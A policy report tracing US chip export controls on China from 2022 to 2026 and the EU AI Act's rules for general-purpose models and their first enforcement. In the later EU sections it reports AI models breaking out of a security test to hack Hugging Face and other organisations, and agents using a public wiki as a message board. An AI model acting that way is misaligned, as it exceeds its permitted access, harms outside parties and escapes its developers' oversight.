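Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. Its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the threshold. Exporting it therefore required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

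About a month after the rule, Nvidia began offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance as the A100 (a TPP of 4,992) but a slower interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second. This put it below the rule's interconnect threshold, so it didn't need a licence. Nvidia later made the same change to the much faster H100 and sold the result as the H800. Buyers could partly make up for the slower interconnect with better software or more chips.

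### How the 2023 rule closed the gap

BIS responded with a new rule on 17 October 2023, roughly eleven months after the A800 appeared. The rule dropped interconnect speed as a criterion and introduced performance density, largely to stop sales of the A800 and H800, according to *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

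Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, counting only the area made with advanced transistors. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0.

According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023), the density measure is meant to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power. Suppose a company makes a chip with a TPP of 1,700 and an area of 250 square millimetres. Its TPP is far below 4,800, but three of these chips have a combined TPP of 5,100, slightly more than one A100, and use slightly less silicon. The chip's density is 6.8, which brings it under the rule.

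The 2023 rule has two tiers for chips designed for data centres:

- BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence for China if a chip has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- An exporter can instead notify BIS and wait 25 days for a possible objection if the chip has a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

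The A800's TPP alone was now enough to put it in the stricter tier. If Nvidia had slowed the chip again to a TPP of 4,790, its performance density would have been 5.8, and BIS would still have had 25 days to object to each new customer order.

Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, which fell just outside both tiers. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. Two trillion more operations per second would have raised its TPP to 2,400 and put it in the lower tier.

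| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Density | Does the 2022 rule apply? | Does the 2023 rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes, upper tier |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes, upper tier |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | About 19 | No | Yes, upper tier |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 was slow at training but had very fast memory, which helps a chip answer users' questions with a trained model. Neither rule measured memory speed. When a rule sets a numerical threshold, a skilled chipmaker can design the best product that stays within it. BIS expects this to some extent, and CSIS reported that BIS planned to update the rules every year.

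The 2023 rule was due to take effect on 17 November, 31 days after release. On 23 October, however, the government again removed the delay for a single firm, telling Nvidia that the new requirements applied to its main data-centre chips immediately.

The new rule also required licences for exports to more than forty further countries, though BIS would normally approve those to countries without a US arms embargo. It covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, so selling to a subsidiary in Malaysia required a licence just as selling to its parent in Beijing did. Sellers do much of the work of enforcing this, because they have to find out who their customers are. Gibson Dunn counted 84 uses of "know" and related words in the 2023 amendments. It added that some exporters might have to calculate the density of thousands of products without the engineers or supplier data to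 do so.

BIS knowingly left one gap open. A commenter had pointed out that Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing any chips. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to respond.

### Rules that did not last

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide. Its diffusion rule gave close US allies almost unrestricted access and limited how many chips most other countries could buy. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, countries and companies that accepted certain security measures would get access to the most advanced US models and large clusters of chips. Most of the rule's requirements were to apply from 15 May 2025.

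On 13 May, two days before compliance was due, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS had written the rule under the previous administration. Both steps were quick, and neither needed a vote in Congress.

The H20's status changed twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off US$4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured the company that shipments could resume. By then the Chinese authorities had doubts about the chip and discouraged domestic firms from buying it.

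In a third measure, at the end of September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms that those companies owned. It suspended the change 42 days later, on 10 November, for one year after a trade truce between the two governments (Federal Register, 2025).

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an improved H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into law 38 days later. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January, the day it was published, without prior public comment. The exemption that lets BIS tighten export controls without a comment period or delay also applies when it loosens them.

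The January rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20, which the government had blocked nine months earlier. Applicants have to meet several conditions:

- Exports to China must not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them.
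- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has sold for use in the United States.
- An independent US laboratory must test samples of each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that people whom US law bars from using the chips cannot reach them remotely.

The easier review covered only buyers inside China and Macau. BIS still presumed it would refuse licences for the same chip if it was going to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country, where US officials might find inspections easier.

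Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The remaining obstacle was China's requirement for import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company was understood to have US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China.

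Reporters have since questioned how carefully BIS reviewed these licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) describes a New York Times investigation into New Matrix, a Beijing firm that the Commerce Department cleared to assemble H200 servers. The firm's office was empty, and it had ties to a company on the US blacklist. If the report is right, requiring buyers to screen their own customers offered little protection in that case, because nobody had properly screened the buyer.

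### The rule of November 2026

The 2023 licence requirement for Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries stayed in force after the US dropped the diffusion rule, but some companies apparently believed that it had gone too. A year later, Quartz (2026) described concern that Chinese AI companies had bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the requirement predated the diffusion rule and still applied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, dates it to November 2023.

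Subsidiaries that bought chips were breaking a rule, whether or not they knew it, but Chinese companies could rent time on someone else's chips abroad without breaking one, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. BIS announced a 132-page interim final rule to address renting on 16 November 2026, three years and one month after it had acknowledged the problem.

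The new rule limits chip sales to any data centre that supplies "significant volumes" of computing power to firms from China or another country under a US arms embargo (ChinaTechNews, *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). It also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence.

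A scandal seems to have been the immediate trigger for the rule. Since 2024, the Commerce and Justice Departments had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, on suspicion that some of the chips had ended up in China. Days before the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in a controversy that included his relationship with a Megaspeed businesswoman. He had returned by early December. The rule came days after the scandal but about two years after the investigation began.

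The US position on exporting AI chips to data centres in Malaysia has changed several times in under two years, and the politics remain unsettled. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over chip sales and that officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response in the week of the president's trip to Beijing.

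Firms nevertheless reacted before most of the new duties applied. *No Red Flags*, an article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. All this happened within 18 days of the announcement. A large supplier has far more to lose from a breach than from one cancelled order, which greatly helps an agency with few inspectors.

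### How many chips reached China anyway

Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China despite the restrictions. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that comes to roughly a million chips.

Part of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

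This gap shows that most of the trade passes through third countries, but the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices. Servers that China imported through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of US$350,000 to US$450,000 each, and only servers full of AI chips cost that much. The average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade was worth about US$11 billion or more for the year.

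The public figures account for far fewer chips than the headline estimate. At US$400,000 each, US$11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or about 220,000 chips if each server holds the usual eight. The rest of the estimate relies on SemiAnalysis's private sources and its comparison of chip production with known data centres outside China. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, and the Southeast Asian figures do not include them. SemiAnalysis sells this data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check all of it. But even the public part would exceed the 2025 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

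Criminal cases cover a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported or tried to export at least US$160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, about 1.5 per cent of the US$11 billion that Nanos and colleagues infer for 2026. The guilty pleas came three years after the first chip rule, which BIS had written in weeks.

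### What the controls did to China's computing power

China's computing power relative to that of the United States is a more useful measure of whether the controls worked than smuggling figures, which show only how many chips get past them.

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled public information on about 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance in their data in March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. But the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have reasons to keep quiet about machines with restricted chips, so China's true share could well be higher. The figures also predate most of the smuggling that Nanos and colleagues describe.

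In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Epoch AI did not attribute the gap in computing capacity to a lack of electricity, which China has in abundance.

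A comparison of two sites cannot give a national ratio, because a country could spread its chips over many smaller data centres. The comparison also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But it is good evidence that in late 2026 Huawei could not yet replace Nvidia at the largest scale.

The controls explain only part of that. Nvidia had a long lead before 2022, and Huawei might have lagged without any US action. The likeliest contribution of US policy to Huawei's low output is the least famous part of the October 2022 rule, its limits on chipmaking equipment. These presume that BIS will refuse a licence for equipment going to Chinese-owned factories that make any of three products:

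- processors at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, with the three-dimensional transistors used in modern chips
- working-memory (DRAM) chips of 18 nanometres or less
- storage (NAND) chips with at least 128 layers

Servers are easier to smuggle than the equipment for a chip factory. A server fits in a crate, but a factory needs hundreds of large machines, along with spare parts and engineers from the machines' makers.

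### The critics' case and the replies

Critics say that the controls cost US firms sales and push China to build its own industry. Writing for investors in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) argues that the restrictions may give Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers an opening that subsidies could not. Comments on the 2022 rule raised similar concerns. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Another commenter predicted that foreign manufacturers would design US parts and software out of their products to escape US jurisdiction.

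BIS replied to the first comment that it shared the concern about controls that disadvantaged only US companies and had tried to keep its rules narrow. It replied to the second that it was watching for signs of such redesign. It refused to narrow its reach over foreign-made goods. BIS thus acknowledged that the controls had a downside but disputed whether it was too great.

CSIS gives a better answer on whether the controls led China to replace foreign chips with its own. China's campaign for self-sufficiency in chips began long before 2022, so the controls introduced that year cannot have caused it. In 2023 Huawei showed that it could obtain seven-nanometre chips made in China. CSIS wrote that if China could make such chips efficiently and in quantity, the controls would lose much of their effect at that level. Otherwise, it wrote, the controls would continue to make production slower and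 more expensive. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that quantity was still a problem three years later.

Half a year after the January 2026 rule eased restrictions on the H200, Nvidia had shipped very few of the chips because Beijing was rationing imports. This is partial evidence against the critics' claim that US restrictions were the main reason for Nvidia's lost sales, since easing them did not bring the customers back. James concludes that the approvals came too late because domestic chips had already taken over much of the market. Critics can reply that Beijing became determined to limit imports only after Washington had cut off its supply, and the episode doesn't rule this out. It does suggest that relaxing the rules now would do little to restore Nvidia's lost sales.

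Nvidia lost billions of dollars in sales to the controls but kept growing. Its annual revenue rose from US$27 billion in the financial year ending January 2023 to US$130 billion two years later, and the controls were in force for nearly all that time. Buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, so it could usually find another customer for a chip it could not sell in China. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China, which is why the 2025 policy change was so costly.

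China also retaliated against the controls. It barred the US memory maker Micron's products from its critical infrastructure and began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. CSIS judged in 2023 that the metal restrictions were mostly a warning.

### What the chip rules regulate

BIS could act quickly on chips partly because they are easier to regulate than most things in AI. They are physical objects that someone has to make and ship across a border. A handful of companies design the best ones, even fewer can manufacture them, and an official can check a chip's performance against its data sheet. BIS expected the 2022 rule to produce about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, a manageable number for a government agency, whereas no comparable list exists of people who use chatbots.

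The rules also target a rival state. BIS justified them by citing Chinese nuclear weapons, missiles, military planning and mass surveillance, and the rules treat companies differently depending on where they are headquartered. They do not depend on what an individual user wants to do with a model. BIS has no involvement when a fraudster in Ohio uses a chatbot that runs on thousands of H100s, or when one in Shanghai uses a chatbot that runs on chips a Chinese company bought legally.

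The controls are indirectly connected to misuse. Johnson links the tightening of November 2026 to growing concern about AI systems that help with hacking and the design of biological weapons. Training a powerful model takes far more computing power than using one, so a shortage of chips could delay a Chinese developer's release of an open-weight model with dangerous abilities, giving defenders time to repair weaknesses in their systems. But the shortage did not stop Chinese companies from releasing the models that CAISI found would help with attacks on software.

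In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same statute to restrict two AI models. Because the models are software, customs officers could not have stopped them at a port.

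## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The chapter's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

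### A late addition to a moving bill

The Commission's original proposal of 21 April 2021 (Pingen 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*) had no chapter on general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by what people use them for. Software that ranks job applicants would have counted as high-risk, so its makers would have had to check its training data, document the software and design it for human supervision. A spam filter would have carried no new duties. The proposal did not define general-purpose AI and covered only systems designed for specific purposes (Verfassungsblog). A language model has no specific purpose until someone builds a product with it, so the duties would have fallen on the company that built the product, which usually knows much less about the model than its developer does.

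The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws, adopted its version of the AI Act on 6 December 2022. According to its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), some duties for high-risk systems would extend to general-purpose AI that might become part of such a system. Before the duties applied, the Commission would have to consult, assess the likely effects and specify how they would apply in an implementing act, a detailed rule made under an existing law.

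The ministers acted six days after ChatGPT's release, so officials must have drafted these provisions earlier. EU governments, like Chinese regulators, had noticed the problem before ChatGPT made it famous. But they had prepared much less than China, which already had a registry of algorithms and rules on synthetic text. The Council had only a plan to write rules later.

The European Parliament went further. Two of its committees approved a text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, and the Parliament's press release *AI Act* announced "tailor-made regimes" for general-purpose AI and models like GPT. The law blog Inside Privacy called the duties for such models perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. The duties would apply directly to developers, whatever products their models were used in. Developers would have to identify and reduce risks, document their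 models and register them in an EU database. If their models generated content, they would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The whole Parliament adopted the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as IO+'s *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI* reports.

Parliament could respond this quickly because it already had a bill to amend. An EU law starts with a Commission proposal, which is slow to prepare. The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and took another 14 months to turn it into the 2021 bill. Legislators who wanted to regulate chatbots in 2023 could skip that stage. They reached a political agreement about 12 months after ChatGPT's release, less time than the Commission had spent on its draft.

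Because of this shortcut, the Commission's assessment of the likely effects of the 2021 text did not cover the chapter on general-purpose models, which was added later. US interim final rules similarly save time by postponing part of the scrutiny.

### The dispute of November 2023

The Council, Parliament and Commission settle the final text of most EU laws in three-way talks called trilogues. Inside Privacy noted that lawmakers hoped to adopt the Act before the end of 2023, ahead of the European elections in June 2024. Negotiators at first made progress on a graduated approach with stricter duties for more powerful models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

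France, Germany and Italy then objected in a joint paper, circulated on 18 November 2023 and summarised in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They wanted a code of conduct for foundation models (a near-synonym for general-purpose models) instead of rules in the Act. Developers would publish data sheets with technical information, bias study results and intended uses. A European body would draw up guidelines, and sanctions would be possible only after repeated breaches.

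The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. This is partly right, since a hospital and a travel agency that use the same model need different safeguards. But a hospital that rents access to a model cannot inspect its training data and has little reason to test whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent. The argument is weaker still for misuse. When a criminal uses a model directly, there is no business in between that a regulator could usefully place duties on, so the developer may be the only firm able to prevent the harm.

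Commercial interests also played a part. Taylor Wessing attributed the change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies, the best known of which were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Both were young firms trying to catch up with US developers.

Parliament insisted on binding rules. Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, had said on 15 November that he did not want to leave the subject to later implementing acts. The law firm Taylor Wessing warned on 27 November that the dispute could jeopardise the whole Act, and the next day a group of AI experts urged the German government in a letter not to drop the rules. The Commission meanwhile proposed a compromise that kept the graduated approach but weakened it.

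The negotiators agreed late on 8 December, 20 days after the joint paper. The approaching elections probably helped, because without a deal the bill would have gone to a new Parliament. Parliament got duties in the law itself, with heavier ones for the most powerful models, while the three governments got a code that developers could help write and use to show that they complied. In the European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its other lead negotiator, Dragos Tudorache, emphasised the rules for large, powerful models.

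### From agreement to enforcement

ChatGPT's release is a convenient trigger, since it allows a comparison with China's Interim Measures.

| Step | Date | Days since ChatGPT's release | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| Council adopts its position | 6 December 2022 | 6 | 0 |
| Parliament adopts its position | 14 June 2023 | 196 | 6 |
| Political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 373 | 12 |
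| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 610 | 20 |
| Legal deadline for the Code of Practice | 2 May 2025 | 884 | 29 |
| Code of Practice appears | 10 July 2025 | 953 | 31 |
| General-purpose duties apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 | 32 |
| Commission can enforce them | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 | 44 |
| Commission sends its first formal requests | 24 August 2026 | 1,363 | 45 |

More than 70 per cent of the time between ChatGPT's release and the start of enforcement passed after politicians had agreed on the rules. Lawyers and translators finished the text, and Parliament and the Council held their formal votes in March and May 2024. The legislators then gave developers a year to prepare and a second year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not penalise anyone.

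China's Measures applied on day 258, so the EU took nearly four times as long. The difference is smaller for the technical details. The EU's Code of Practice was ready on day 953, and China's national standard for testing chatbots took effect on day 1,067. But Chinese developers could consult an official technical document from February 2024, well before the EU had a first draft of its Code.

### What developers must do

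The chapter places four duties on nearly all developers of general-purpose models, which the Act calls providers:

- They keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the regulator on request.
- They give companies that build products with the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
- They adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including requests from rights holders who do not want their work used for training.
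- They publish a summary of the training data.

The Commission wrote a template for that summary. Providers use it to list the main data collections and explain their other sources, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, published by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The template is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

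According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, developers who release a model under an open-source licence may be exempt from the documentation duties. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's highest category.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer running 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers would cross that threshold after about 93 days. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training used less computing power.

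Like the thresholds in the US chip rules, this one is easy for a company to check but likely to become outdated. Developers keep getting better results from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model may eventually need fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. Legislators anticipated this and let the Commission change the number without a new statute. On Verfassungsblog, Emborg recommended this kind of delegated power for a different part of the Act.

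ActuIA, a French publication on AI, lists GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B among the models above the threshold when the duties began to apply. But all four came out before August 2025. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so only new releases had to comply in 2025.

Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks they pose, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted in Fortune (2026), includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation.

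Most of that list concerns misuse, so the EU's chapter requires the largest developers to find out whether a model helps with a cyberattack. China's national standard for chatbots does not explicitly require this.

The chapter has less effect on people who alter an open-weight model after downloading it. Under the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests needs only a tiny fraction of that, so a person who does this will usually have no duties under the chapter, though they may break criminal law.

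### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. EU product law usually leaves such details to European standards bodies, which work slowly. As a stopgap, legislators provided for a Code of Practice explaining how to comply, with a deadline of 2 May 2025, three months before the duties applied.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, began the process in July 2024. ActuIA reports that thirteen independent experts led the work and consulted more than a hundred organisations. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and invited comments on each. Developers wanted fewer and vaguer commitments, while copyright holders and safety groups wanted more. The US government's mission to the EU also objected to the draft in April 2025.

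The Code appeared on 10 July, 69 days after the experts' May deadline. The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July and the template for training-data summaries on 24 July, nine days before developers had to start using it. Companies had known their general duties for more than a year, but they had about three weeks to learn exactly what the law required of them.

In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, cited the delay when they asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for two years. The Commission refused to move any dates.

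The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. They commit to deciding in advance how much risk they will accept, testing each model against that limit, and sending the AI Office a report on the model. They have five days to make a first report after learning that a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if it is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

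By the time the duties began to apply, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the Code, as had Mistral, whose interests the French government had defended in 2023. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code did not exempt it from the law. A developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties. This legal backing distinguishes the Code from most of the voluntary programmes that Marchant and a colleague collected, and from the French, German and Italian plan of 2023, under which companies would have faced sanctions only after repeatedly breaking a code that had no such duties behind it.

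### A year of duties without penalties

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the AI Office could do no more than talk to developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official Q&A page, describes "technical compliance dialogues" in which developers supplied information and the Office pressed them to improve how they assess risk. It also says that most of the relevant developers had signed the Code and were putting it into practice.

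Firms responded much less to the duty to disclose training data. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* describes vague disclosures by major developers some months after the duty began to apply. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that by August 2026 many firms had still published only sketchy information or none.

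In November 2026, by contrast, Nvidia and its partners stopped shipments to four Southeast Asian countries within days of the new US chip rule. The comparison is imperfect because holding back a shipment is easier than tracing the sources of billions of web pages. But the exporters faced serious penalties, while the AI developers knew that nobody could fine them for another year. A detailed summary of training data might also have helped copyright holders sue the developers.

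### The first enforcement steps

The Commission's powers form a ladder, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out by article of the Act:

1. The Commission can request documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.
3. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It would normally hold a structured dialogue first, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
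4. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can demand access to a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can do so if a developer's documents are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk.

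The powers began around the time that two companies disclosed hacks by their own AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, 31 July) reported that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies.

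The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Reports differ on who received which questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. On the same day, Euractiv published an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the Commission had sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies, but security questions only to some developers of the most advanced models.

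The two accounts are compatible if the security questions were an extra part for a smaller group. Mätzler describes them as additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, and he is well placed to know because he represents AI providers in dealings with the Office. The Commission's public announcement on 1 September, covered in AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), gave less detail, confirming requests to more than 30 companies without naming them.

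The Commission has not confirmed that OpenAI or Anthropic received an August request. Cornelißen relays a report that the letters went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and both firms were already in contact with it. Virkkunen likewise told Euractiv that some developers had not received the security questions because the Commission had been talking closely with them for months.

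Virkkunen said the security questions were mostly about how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. They also covered outside evaluators' access to models and how developers monitor what customers do with a released model. This monitoring bears directly on misuse, because developers have to watch for abuse in order to stop it.

According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request to a company that ignored the first, and could fine the company if it ignored that one too.

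The Commission's tone hardened in September. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites press reports that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. On 11 September, Regnier publicly raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention recalls in connection with specific incidents.

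In October the Commission sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Commission was demanding answers from both. A Euronews investigation, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), found that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

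The Commission sent the two firms further questions in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, how the firms had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Reports of the November questions may partly describe the October letters, since Bloomberg, the most recent source, dates the requests only to October.

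Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December, it had announced no fines or recalls under the chapter on general-purpose models.

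The time to enforcement depends on the starting point. The first formal requests came 1,363 days after ChatGPT's release. After the disclosures of July 2026, the Commission took about three months to send formal requests to the two companies concerned. The second figure is more relevant to how quickly the AI Office reacts to a new danger, now that it has its powers. A fine would take much longer. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2025, two years after opening proceedings against the social network X.

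The Commission seems to expect long cases here too. It has five years to impose a fine, and *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a draft rule under which any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The draft dates from October 2026, so the Commission was still writing part of its procedure two months after its powers began.

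### Whether the chapter covers the first case

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research activities, and the models escaped during internal tests. The Council's text of December 2022 already excluded AI used only for research and development.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around the problem by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk properly during internal research. The Act offers some support for this, because at least one duty begins before release. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing a systemic-risk model. But the other duties may not begin that early, and OpenAI and Anthropic could contest a fine in court.

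The incidents also differ from misuse. Nobody told the models to hack Hugging Face, so the first test of the chapter concerns AI that acted against its operators' wishes. Regulators dealing with escaped agents have less time to check whether developers notice fraudsters among their customers. Only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

A recall would also be much less effective for an open-weight model than for one that runs only on its developer's servers, because people who have saved a copy can keep using it.

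### The high-risk rules that the EU postponed

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the Commission proposed in 2021, have moved more slowly than its rules for general-purpose models, which were added later. High-risk systems include AI for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI inside products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery.

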